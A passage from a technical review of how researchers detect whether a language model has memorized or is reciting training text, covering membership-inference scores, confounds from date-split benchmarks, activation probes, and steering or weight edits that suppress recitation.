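Researchers have mostly tested these scores on membership inference, the task of distinguishing texts that were in the training data (members) from texts that weren't (non-members). The published results are hard to reconcile. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K%, while other tests of the same score gave results close to chance.

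Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of non-members. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers have often taken old texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members. A detector can then succeed by recognizing the period. Duan and colleagues showed the effect with the Pythia models, whose training data is public. They first compared Wikipedia articles from the training set with articles that the data's creators had randomly held out. They then kept the same kind of members and used articles written from August 2023 onward as non-members. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model:

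| Score | Randomly held-out articles | Later articles |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| zlib ratio | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Reference model | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Altered copies | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Min-K% | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The later articles contain new names, events and phrases. About 14% of their seven-word sequences appear in the training data, compared with more than 30% for the held-out articles. That alone makes the later articles harder for a model to predict.

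Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to identify training texts without using the language model. On WikiMIA, a popular benchmark of Wikipedia pages about events, a rule that looked only for dates in the text caught 52% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The best published detector caught 43% at the same error rate, and a classifier that counted words caught 95%. Methods like these beat the best reported detector on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. *Gap-K%* (2026) still tests its detector on WikiMIA, though also on a benchmark built to keep members and non-members similar.

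Detection scores stay low when members and non-members are split at random. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran eleven detectors, including Min-K%++, on six kinds of text with Pythia 6.9B and got AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54. Newer results are only slightly better. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports 0.60 for Min-K%++ on Wikipedia and 0.54 on general web text, with the largest Pythia model. Scores are higher for GitHub code in several studies. But Meeus and colleagues found that word counts alone also separate members from non-members in one widely used GitHub set, whose creators had removed non-members that overlapped too much with the training data.

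Better detectors would bring only limited improvement. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used one of the strongest known methods, which requires training many reference models. It did better than guessing on models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Duan and colleagues suggest that a single text leaves little trace when a model is trained on an enormous collection for only about one pass.

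Repeating a passage in the training data makes it easier to detect from the model's probabilities. Meeus and colleagues also tested artificial passages that researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The reference-model score reached an AUC of 0.54 for passages planted 10 times, 0.62 for those planted 100 times and 0.70 for those planted 1,000 times.

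Recited text may be easier to spot than training text as a whole. The near-chance scores are averages over all training text, most of which the model never reproduces. A model is unlikely to recite a long passage unless it gives that passage high probability. Low perplexity should therefore catch most long recitations, but it also catches a great deal of other text.

### CopyCheck and its 90%

By far the best result comes from *As If We've Met Before* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CopyCheck, a tool that sorts books into those a model trained on and those it didn't. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 90.1% for Llama 7B and 91.6% for Llama 2 7B. Detectors that used probabilities reached 50.6% to 54.6% on the same books.

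CopyCheck measures how unsure a model is, but only after giving it some further training:

1. Take 50 books under suspicion, a mixture of seen and unseen, and label them all 1. Add 50 books published after the model's release and label them 0.
2. Cut the books into 512-word excerpts and train the model to give the right label for each excerpt.
3. Have the retrained model label each suspected excerpt ten times with small random variations, and measure how uncertain and inconsistent the answers are. Do this with three different methods of variation.
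4. Combine the measurements for each book and sort the books into two groups. The group with less uncertainty counts as seen.

Li and colleagues argue that the model is more confident about the seen books because it trained on them twice, first in its original training and again in step 2. But every seen book in the test is old and every unseen book dates from 2023 or later, so the books' age could also explain the result. In step 2, old books always have the label 1, while new books have the label 1 if they are under suspicion and 0 if they are in the comparison set. A model that could distinguish old books from new ones would therefore get consistent labels for the old books but contradictory labels for the new ones. It would end up confident about the "seen" books and uncertain about the "unseen" ones even if it had trained on none of them before step 2.

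The books differ enough for this to work. The 50 seen books and 50 of the unseen ones come from the BookMIA benchmark. Das and colleagues used a word-counting classifier to distinguish seen from unseen excerpts in BookMIA, with an AUC of 0.91. Meeus and colleagues report 0.94 and found that formatting also differed, including the treatment of contractions such as "didn't". When Das and colleagues allowed no author to appear in both the training and test data, the AUC was still 0.80.

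If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUCs of 0.80 and 0.94 correspond to balanced accuracies of roughly 73% and 86%. These figures are for single excerpts, and CopyCheck combines about 100 per book, which would usually raise accuracy. Recognizing the period could therefore account for the whole 90%. It could also explain why the probability-based detectors did so much worse, since they had no labels to teach them the difference between old and new books.

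Li and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of time by pairing scientific papers from 2023 with papers from either 2018 or 2022. Balanced accuracy was between 79% and 88%, and the 2018 papers were no easier to separate from the 2023 papers than the 2022 papers were. This is the best evidence for CopyCheck, especially since word counts do poorly on the same collection, with an AUC of about 0.60. But the papers are still split by date, and a seven-billion-parameter language model can detect changes in research topics that word counts would miss.

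Combining excerpts might also help for a legitimate reason. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference does work on large models when it pools evidence from many documents. To find out which explanation is right, someone could run CopyCheck on a model that never trained on the "seen" books. If CopyCheck still sorted the books correctly, it would be detecting their age. Without that test, the 90% isn't good evidence that a model's uncertainty reflects what it has read.

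### What confidence can tell the model itself

A researcher can calculate any of these scores after the fact, but a model in the middle of a sentence has much less information. The zlib ratio needs a compression program, the reference score needs a second model, and the prior-aware ratio needs thousands of extra runs with unrelated openings. In the invented example, the model would have the two identical values of 0.77 but not the P(suffix) values that distinguish the two cases.

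Even the 0.77 isn't readily available to the model. Once the decoding rule picks a token, the model receives that token as input for the next step, but not its probability. Later steps can use the activations that most layers computed for earlier tokens, but not the last layer's output, from which the model computes the probabilities. A model could therefore take its earlier confidence into account only if activations in the lower layers also carried that information.

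If a model could read its own token probabilities, they would be more useful for ruling out recitation than for detecting it. To have even a one in 100,000 chance of producing a particular 50-token passage word for word, a model must give the passage's tokens an average probability of about 0.79 (the geometric mean). At an average of 0.5, the chance is about one in 10¹⁵. A model that had assigned substantial probability to several words at every step would therefore have good reason to say that it wasn't reciting a long passage exactly. It couldn't rule out a paraphrase or a short quotation this way.

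High confidence, however, doesn't show that a model is reciting. A model can be nearly certain of the next word because it has memorized a license, because the phrase is a cliché, or because the word appeared two lines earlier. Li and colleagues note that models are often overconfident, especially after further training, so a chat assistant may be just as confident in sentences it has composed itself. If a model could consult only its confidence, it could accurately report only that the words in such a passage were easy to predict.

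## Detecting recitation in a model's activations

A model's activations include the steps that led to each prediction, so they might show whether it was recalling the next word, copying it or guessing it, which its confidence can't show. In 2024 Slonski looked for a sign of recitation in the activations of Pythia 1B and reported a very clear one. This is an early result from one small model, and it depends heavily on how the examples were labeled.

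### From 100 passages to one neuron

Slonski tested the model on famous speeches, Bible passages, poems, song lyrics, licenses and other well-known texts and kept 100 that it had memorized, judging by its very high confidence in the correct words. Slonski paired each with a text of similar style and length that the model had not memorized. Slonski then labeled at most 100 tokens per text by hand, leaving out any part of a famous text that the model had not memorized. This gave 10,000 tokens, half of them memorized.

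The next step was to find activations that differed between the two halves. Slonski ranked them by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

d = (mean for memorized tokens − mean for other tokens) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within the groups. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff sorts about 69% of tokens correctly when d is 1 and 99% when d is about 4.7. Many activations had a d above 1, and these were most common in the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The individual units of the MLPs are the model's neurons. The best neuron in layer 10 gave the 99% accuracy mentioned earlier. Slonski picked it from many thousands and doesn't describe testing it on new texts, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

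Training a good probe takes more than 10,000 tokens, so Slonski used a neuron in layer 10, which had proved reliable in further checks, to label more. The model processed 200,000 documents, about 400 million tokens, from a public collection called SlimPajama. Slonski labeled a run of ten or more tokens as memorized if the neuron stayed on the "memorized" side of its cutoff throughout, and as not memorized if it stayed on the other side. Slonski collected a million tokens of each kind and trained probes on the activations at each layer. On tokens held back from training, the probes matched the labels 99.9% of the time.

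### What the 99.9% measures

Those labels came from a neuron, and nobody searched Pythia's training data to confirm them. The 99.9% therefore measures how well the probes agree with the neuron. From layer 10 onward, the neuron feeds into the activations that the probes read. But the probes were already very accurate at layer 3, before the model computes that neuron, so they can't simply have been copying it. The test was also easy because it excluded passages that switched between recitation and composition every few words, which would never have produced the required ten consistent tokens.

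Slonski also raises the possibility that the probe might have learned to recognize genre, since the memorized tokens in the large set came mostly from books, speeches, licenses and disclaimers, while the others could come from any kind of text. Slonski therefore tested the probe on a hand-picked set in which both groups came from the same genres, so that it had to distinguish, for example, a memorized poem from an unmemorized one. Accuracy stayed near 100%, so genre probably doesn't explain most of the result, although Slonski doesn't say whether these texts were separate from the ones used to choose the neuron.

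The same-genre test can't rule out confidence, because the model was surer of the memorized poem than of the other one. Other results do count against it. The activation that tracks certainty in general is a different one from the neuron behind the labels, and its value has a correlation of about −0.7 with the probability of the top token. And the memorization probe sometimes gave high readings where the model was predicting badly. Slonski read through 1,000 sequences that the probe had flagged even though their average loss was above 2, which means a typical probability below 14% for each correct token:

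| What the flagged text was | Share |
|---|---|
| Mostly memorized, with a few unpredictable words | 79.2% |
| Calls to action, such as "Click here to..." | 10.6% |
| Disclaimers | 7.4% |
| Other | 2.8% |

Most of the first group were templates in which only a name or a few details changed, and Slonski counts these as correct detections. The calls to action and disclaimers were false detections. So the probe measures more than confidence, but it also seems to respond to the style of boilerplate even when the model has no particular text to recite.

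Slonski then trained a second probe, giving memorized tokens lower target scores the higher their loss. The average score on the wrongly flagged tokens dropped from 0.91 to 0.27, while the average on correctly flagged ones dropped only from 0.94 to 0.82. But because the new labels incorporate the model's confidence, the second probe is weaker evidence for a signal separate from confidence.

### What moves the reading

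Slonski also tried to fool the probe by changing the text before a speech. The readings below run from 0 (not memorized) to 100 (memorized) and cover the speech's first 20 usable tokens. Layer 15 is the last layer.

| Speech and what surrounded it | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New speech alone | 53.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| New, after "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
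| New, after five memorized speeches | 87.5 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| Memorized speech alone | 64.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Memorized, in the middle of a random book | 58.0 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| Memorized, after five versions reworded with synonyms | 61.3 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| Memorized, after five exact copies | 60.4 | 37.6 | 40.8 |

A mention of the Bible raised the reading for a new speech in the early layers but had almost no effect by the last ones. Five memorized speeches had a more lasting effect, but the reading usually fell to zero after the first 20 tokens. The probe is therefore least reliable just after a quotation, which is a problem when an answer quotes Lincoln and then comments on him.

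Copying from the prompt seems to compete with recall. When Slonski placed reworded versions above a memorized speech, the recitation reading halved and the loss on the speech rose from 0.15 to 0.92. The model still had the speech memorized, but it apparently relied on the reworded versions and gave the original words lower probability. The repetition probe's reading rose, as it did with exact copies. Slonski describes this as a tug-of-war but doesn't claim to have shown that two separate mechanisms compete.

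Inserting a period between every two words of a memorized text made the model's predictions much worse, though the probe still detected memorization. In one text, the model had put all its probability on "blood" after "tears and". With the periods inserted, it split its probability evenly between "blood" and "sweat". A high probe reading therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will predict the next word correctly.

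### Other models and stricter controls

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, came closest to repeating the result on other models. For each memorized text, such as the MIT software license, they wrote two paraphrases that the model had not memorized. They trained a probe to separate originals from first paraphrases using all the texts but one, and tested it on the text they had left out. The probe therefore couldn't succeed by learning the words of particular passages. Since a probe can sometimes separate two unmemorized texts as well, they repeated the procedure with one paraphrase against the other and took the difference:

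gap = accuracy on original versus paraphrase − accuracy on paraphrase versus paraphrase

The gap, averaged over the layers, was 27 to 33 percentage points in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, 19 points in GPT-2 Medium and 30 points in Mistral 7B. Each figure is based on at most eight texts.

A model with random weights has memorized nothing, so its gap should be about zero. In an untrained copy of Pythia 70M, Rupa and Andy found a gap of 18.8 points, compared with 32.3 after training. Nearly three fifths of the average effect must therefore come from something other than memory. A likely cause is the wording, since one paraphrase of the MIT license begins "Permission is explicitly denied", which is unusual for a license. The gap in the untrained model was largest in the first layer and had disappeared by the last, while in the trained model it peaked at 64 points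 in layer 4 and was still 24 points in the last layer. Readings from deeper layers are therefore better evidence of memory.

Rupa and Andy also tested the probe on 30 passages that they had confirmed were in Pythia's training data, and it reached 96.5% accuracy. But they chose passages on which the model predicted 98% of the tokens correctly and controls on which it predicted 35%, so the model's confidence could explain much of the probe's accuracy. Twenty-eight of the 30 passages also came from GitHub. Their strictest test used 12 pairs of memorized and unmemorized continuations, with the two in each pair sharing an opening and closely matched in vocabulary. Accuracy fell to between 59% and 73%. That is still better than guessing, and Pythia 70M is a tiny model, but the drop suggests that easy comparisons account for part of the near-perfect scores elsewhere.

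Researchers can keep confidence out of the labels by comparing the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) applies this comparison to single tokens. A token's score, ω, is its log probability under the model minus its log probability under the reference model. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give "is" a high probability, so its ω is near zero. Only a model trained on the sentence gives those digits a high probability, so their ω is high. To test the score, Zhang and colleagues measured how much training on particular sequences had raised the probability of each token in Pythia 6.9B. Scores from a smaller pair of Pythia models identified the tokens that had gained most with an AUC of 0.95, while the model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. Researchers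 need the reference model only to prepare the labels, and the probe that Zhang and colleagues built with it reads only the activations.

### Taking the signal away

If a probe's direction in the activations plays a part in recitation, removing it should make the model recite less. Slonski changed the activations as the model ran:

new activations = a − α(a · w)²w

Here a is the list of activations, w is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and a · w measures how strongly the activations point that way. Squaring that value concentrates the change on tokens where it is large. The strength α could differ from layer to layer, and an automated search tested settings to find ones that raised the loss on memorized text to match the loss on new text, without changing the loss on new text.

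It worked on both counts. In Martin Luther King Jr.'s line about children who will "one day live in a nation", the model had given "nation" nearly all the probability. Afterwards, its top predictions were "house" at 22%, "place" at 11% and "world" at 6%, all of which fit the grammar and the sense. However, the search could adjust many layers to get this outcome, and Slonski reports no comparison with random directions, so it is hard to know how much the result depends on the probe's direction.

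Rupa and Andy got a different result with a simpler change. They removed the probe's direction completely, but at only one layer of Pythia 70M. The gap at that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model kept reciting, and its average probability for each memorized token dropped by only about 5% to 11%. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal. The two results are compatible, because Slonski changed many layers at once and could push the activations well past the neutral point. Rupa and Andy's result shows that a probe can detect a sign of memorization on which recitation hardly depends, which matters for any plan to test a model's self-reports by altering such a signal.

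Zhang and colleagues used one direction to detect recitation and another to suppress it, because the activations that reveal recitation need not be the ones that cause it. Their system changes the activations at one layer only when the probe's reading passes a threshold. In Pythia 6.9B, the share of test passages that the model completed exactly fell from 89% to 7%, but perplexity on other text rose from 19.5 to 29.2, so the change also damaged ordinary prediction. In a separate test on Pythia 2.8B, the system intervened only after two high readings in a row. Exact reproduction fell from 67% to 18% while perplexity rose only from 22.4 to 24.0, so general damage can't explain most of the suppression in that test.

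A developer could also prevent recitation by filtering the output instead of changing the activations. In *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, Patel and Wang (2024) trained probes to detect recitation and used rejection sampling to discard flagged continuations and draw new ones. The probes needed fewer examples and parameters than text classifiers and generalized better to kinds of data they had not been trained on. A text classifier receives only the words, so it has to learn what memorized text tends to look like. If one model recites a sentence and another composes the same one, telling them apart requires information about the models themselves. Patel and Wang's result suggests that activations provide some of that information, although a probe can also use whatever else the model has computed about the text.

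### How a recalled word takes shape

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied when a memorized word appears during a model's computation in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*. They used idioms such as "make a mountain out of a molehill", whose last word is hard to guess if you don't know the idiom and has no good alternative if you do. They removed short idioms and ones whose ending was easy to guess from part of the phrase, which left 814. GPT-2 Medium completed 45% of them correctly.

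Haviv and colleagues computed word probabilities from every layer's output and not just the last one's, which shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. For idioms that the model knew, they found two phases:

1. The correct word climbs from a rank in the thousands to near the top of the list, while its probability stays close to zero. In GPT-2 Large this lasts until about layer 20.
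2. In the upper layers its probability rises steeply, ending above 0.6 on average. For ordinary Wikipedia text the final figure was about 0.2.

Disabling MLP neurons in the early layers harmed recall, but disabling those in the upper layers did not. Classifiers that used a word's rank and probability at different layers distinguished known idioms from other predictions with 77% to 85% accuracy.

Some of that accuracy must come from confidence, since probability was one of the inputs. The two-phase pattern isn't specific to recitation, because Haviv and colleagues also saw it when models completed facts such as a person's native language. A familiar idiom is only a few words long and appears in a great many documents, so completing one is at most a very small case of recitation.

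Researchers have since applied similar methods to larger models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Math, which had memorized answers to some benchmark questions. The probability of a memorized answer first rose around layers 18 to 20, fell, and then rose sharply at layer 23. In the comparison models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the answer's probability stayed negligible until the last few layers. Differences between model families could explain this contrast, but Qwen3-8B, from the same family as Qwen2.5-Math, also had a weaker early signal on a question where it failed to produce the answer.

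*LogitTrace* (2025) uses such layer-by-layer paths to detect leaked benchmark questions. Researchers usually can't check whether a question was in the training data, so the paper defines a memorized answer as one with high probability and a clear lead over the alternatives. This definition again makes confidence part of the label.

Researchers do not agree on which layers matter most for reciting whole paragraphs. According to the summary in *Guess or Recall?* (2025), Stoehr and colleagues (2024) found that memorized paragraphs produced larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did. A gradient measures how much a small change in a weight would affect the loss. They also linked memorization to one attention head in those layers, a component that carries information from one token to another. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) instead reduced recitation by switching off attention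 in the highest layers, with little harm to other performance. These findings are compatible if lower layers retrieve a passage and higher layers help to express it. *Guess or Recall?* proposes instead that different forms of memorization depend on different layers. If so, the layers that matter most would vary with the mix of texts in each study.

### Does recitation have its own machinery?

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that no part of a model does nothing but recite. If they are right, a detector can't work simply by monitoring such a part. They continued training two copies of a Pythia model on the same data, except that one copy's data also included a set of new passages, repeated many times. Any difference between the two copies should come from those passages.

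The copy that had never seen the passages still predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly. For the rest, Huang and colleagues took activations from the copy that had seen the passages and put them into the one that hadn't. At many layers, this produced the next memorized word or two, but almost never four in a row. They then transferred only the input to an attention or MLP component and let the second copy compute the output with its own weights. In most layers, this still worked in more than half of the cases where the first transfer had worked. For a few components in the early layers, the rate was only around 30%, and Huang and colleagues think these components probably store some of the memorized text.

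In another test, they replaced the activations for words in a passage's opening with activations from random text. This changed only some of the later words. A closing parenthesis, for example, depended on the opening parenthesis rather than on the words that had triggered the recitation. The model seems to recall some of the words and fill in the rest as it would in any other text.

This would explain why recitation is hard to remove. Huang and colleagues tested three methods meant to make a small model forget particular passages, then shifted the prompts by a few words or swapped in synonyms. With the altered prompts, the model reproduced 10 to 15 more tokens on average. For two of the methods, the share of passages it reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%.

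Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a partial separation in the weights of OLMo 2. Curvature here means how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in some direction. A memorized passage is sensitive to changes in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so averaged over many texts they look flat. Directions that most texts use stay curved in the average. Merullo and colleagues used this as follows:

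1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model, recording the activations that enter each MLP weight matrix and the gradients at its output.
2. Use these records to split the matrix into components and estimate the average curvature of each.
3. Keep the most curved components until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and delete the others.

They did this in three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. Exact recitation of passages from the training data fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and recitation of a separate set of historical quotations fell to 16.1%. A rival method that trains on the specific passages to be forgotten left 60% of those quotations intact. So recited passages do seem to share a dependence on the flatter components. The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, and its effect on other abilities was uneven:

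| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The edit also harmed recall of rarely mentioned facts more than recall of common ones. A simpler method of splitting the weights, which ignores curvature, suppressed recitation about as well in this model, so curvature may not be essential.

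These results suggest that recitation differs from composition in degree rather than in kind. Recitation relies more heavily on some weights, but those weights also help with arithmetic and obscure facts, and ordinary language processing supplies many of the recited words. A detector needs only a consistent difference in the activations, so it can work even if no machinery is dedicated to recitation. But a probe trained only on recited passages and ordinary prose might also flag a newly composed sentence that states a rare fact, so it was important that Slonski included recalled facts among the negative examples.

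The overlap also affects what a probe might be detecting from one token to the next. In a Qwen model trained on math problems, Zhang and colleagues found that stretches of tokens with a positive ω lasted only 1.64 tokens on average. Slonski's probe was trained on long stretches, and its reading stays high through most of a famous speech, including on words that any model could guess. It probably detects passages the model knows rather than the particular words it had to recall. The reading would be just as high if a user had typed the passage, since the activations depend only on the text. Detecting recitation would therefore also require a record of which words the model produced.

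## Signals of familiarity and of factual recall

Like Slonski's memorization probe, some other detectors could be mistaken for detectors of recitation. Some researchers have looked for signs that a text is familiar from training, and others for signs that a question calls for memory rather than reasoning. A model could show both signs while writing a sentence that nobody has written before.

### With the document and without it

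Many chatbots search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before answering, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. If a document was also in the training data, the model could write a faithful-looking answer from memory without using the copy in the prompt. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, tried to find traces of this with a method they call Computational Reality Monitoring. The name comes from psychologists' work on how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined. The method works as follows:

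1. Give the model the same request twice, for instance to continue a passage, once with the document in the prompt and once without it.
2. Record the activations at the last token in both runs and subtract one set from the other. The result describes how the document changed the model's state at each layer.
3. Using 100 documents, find the main direction of these changes at each layer. This step doesn't use any labels.
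4. Project each document's change onto that direction, which reduces it to one number per layer.
5. Train a simple classifier on these numbers, from 10 to 23 layers depending on the model, to predict whether the document was in the training data.

Step 4 is a single multiplication:

shift = (h_with − h_without) · v

Here h_with and h_without are the activations from the two runs, and v is the direction from step 3, scaled to length 1.

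Yu and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 250 passages from WikiMIA, the Wikipedia benchmark. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, while the best of three probability scores, including perplexity and Min-K%, reached only 0.55 to 0.60 on the same passages. The full method also measures how much the document changes the output text and its probabilities, but leaving out those measurements changed the average AUC by only 0.003, so nearly all the information the classifier used was in the activations. Much of that information was available from a single run, since a classifier that used only the last layer's activations for the document averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for the full method.

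The seen and unseen passages might have differed in subject, so Yu and colleagues matched each seen passage with the unseen one closest to it in meaning. In the three models they tested this way, the AUC shifted by at most 0.06, to 0.92, 0.84 and 0.73. This was a demanding control, since a simpler detector that measured only the size of the change, not its direction, fell from 0.93 to 0.58 in Mistral 7B. Subject matter therefore doesn't explain most of the main result.

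Matching passages by subject doesn't remove the difference in their dates, which word counts alone can detect on WikiMIA. The labels are also doubtful. Yu and colleagues report that the seen passages date from before March 2017 and the unseen ones from after February 2018. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on text up to the end of 2023, so the model had probably been trained on many of the "unseen" passages. A classifier that separates the two groups in Llama 3.1 is therefore more likely to be detecting their age than whether the model saw them in training. A second test, on the BookMIA collection of books, gave AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97, but word counts alone do about as well there.

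On a third benchmark, MIMIR, the method's score fell to between 0.49 and 0.55. Duan and colleagues built MIMIR from the training and test portions of the Pile, the public collection used to train the Pythia models, so its seen and unseen texts come from the same sources. This contradicts the explanation given by Yu and colleagues, who say that the two groups come from different collections and that this hides the signal. Different sources would also have made the groups easier to separate.

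The simplest explanation for the collapse is that the method fails when dates no longer help it, but the result doesn't prove this because MIMIR's labels are correct only for models trained on the Pile. Llama, Mistral and Qwen trained on other collections, which probably included many of the Wikipedia articles held out of the Pile. Still, the high scores all come from benchmarks on which a detector can succeed without any memory of the texts.

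Yu and colleagues also added random noise to the activations in blocks of layers. Noise in the earliest layers lowered the detector's AUC by 0.26 to 0.41, while noise in most of the later blocks they had singled out lowered it by about 0.02 to 0.05. They call this causal evidence, but they did not measure how the noise affected the model's writing. The experiment shows which layers the detector depends on and leaves open whether the model uses the signal.

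Even with perfect labels, the classifier would predict only whether a document was in the training data. Yu and colleagues say that it does not show which source the model used for any individual output. A model can still read a familiar document from the prompt instead of reciting it from memory, and an unfamiliar document can contain passages close enough to the training data to trigger recall. Yu and colleagues propose experiments that force a model to use either the document or its memory, so that researchers know the source of each output.

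### A single run, and 2,085 measurements

In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) run each text through the model only once. At every layer, their method, memTrace, measures how confident a prediction from that layer would be, how narrowly the attention heads focus, and how far the activations move before the next layer. They expected smaller movements on familiar text, because training might have taught the model a shortcut to the right prediction. For Pythia 1B, memTrace produces 2,085 measurements. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses the measurements to sort the texts into seen and unseen.

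The average AUC across several benchmarks was 0.85. Makhija and colleagues included Pythia and other models that had trained on the Pile, for which MIMIR's labels are correct. These are some of the AUCs for Pythia 1B:

| Method | WikiMIA (split by date) | MIMIR Wikipedia (random split) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MIA-Tuner | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| memTrace | 0.80 | 0.89 |

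MIA-Tuner, which retrains the model to answer whether a text was in its training data, is nearly perfect when the seen and unseen texts differ in date, but no better than guessing when they don't. memTrace did well in both cases, so dates can't explain its result. Makhija and colleagues found that the model's confidence varied more from token to token on seen text, with very high confidence at certain points. An average such as perplexity could hide this difference.

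The result for another model, Meta's LLaMA 7B, casts doubt on this explanation. memTrace reached 0.90 with it on the same Wikipedia articles. Meta had trained LLaMA on copies of Wikipedia from mid-2022, which would have included nearly all the articles that the Pile's creators held out in 2020. LLaMA had therefore seen both groups in training, apart from some edits, and a detector of familiarity should have scored about 0.5. Some other difference between the groups, either in the articles or in how the test handled them, must have raised the score, and it could have raised the Pythia scores too.

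The signal memTrace detects depends on wording. Makhija and colleagues gave the classifier copies of seen Wikipedia articles in which another model had replaced about 15% of the words. With Pythia 1B, it labeled only about 15% of these copies as seen. They write that the differences memTrace detects appear "even though the model may not have memorized the content". They therefore claim that it detects exposure to a text, which is a much weaker claim than that it detects recitation.

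*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes of a model's activations with a classifier that received only the text. For Tülu 3, an open chat model, the probes had to distinguish examples used in its final stage of training from similar ones that its developers had left out. The best probes reached AUCs of about 0.55 on one collection of examples and 0.61 on another. For Qwen2 7B, tested on texts split by date, the best probe reached 0.78, well above the text-only classifier, but differences in date could still explain part of that. The Tülu 3 results are the more believable estimate of how much activations reveal about whether a model has trained on a particular text.

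### Recognizing a subject

Familiarity with a subject seems to be easier to find than familiarity with a text. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking activations down into many simpler directions. Some of these directions indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as a person or a place, as one about which it can recall facts. (*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that activations can even reveal the order in which a model learned about different subjects.)

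Changing the activations along the recognition directions could also make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have declined to answer. This is better evidence that the model uses the signal than a high probe score, since the signal helps determine whether the model answers. But the signal concerns the subject, so Lincoln's name should trigger it even if every sentence of the bridge speech is new.

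### From memory to reasoning along one direction

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make a claim that sounds closer to recitation. They compared questions that call for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", with questions that call for memory, such as "What is the capital city of the USA?" At each layer, they recorded the activations at the last token of the question, just before the model began its answer, and computed

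r = (mean activations on reasoning questions) − (mean activations on memory questions)

This is called the difference in means. The more strongly a question's activations point along r, the more they resemble those for a typical reasoning question.

Some of the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each of these from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and Hong and colleagues split them into memory and reasoning questions at 0.5. The other reasoning questions were math word problems, including some from GSM8K. The other memory questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and the humanities part of a Chinese exam. The direction separated the two kinds of question in four families of models. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. Programming tasks, which plausibly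 need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

To test whether the direction affects performance, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model worked:

new activations = a + αr

A positive α pushes the model toward the reasoning side, and a negative one toward the memory side. They used positive values for reasoning questions and negative values for memory questions, and tuned the strength on separate examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

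| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

In one example, Llama 3 8B was asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. It first used reasoning and answered a quarter of the original speed. When steered toward memory, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't change.

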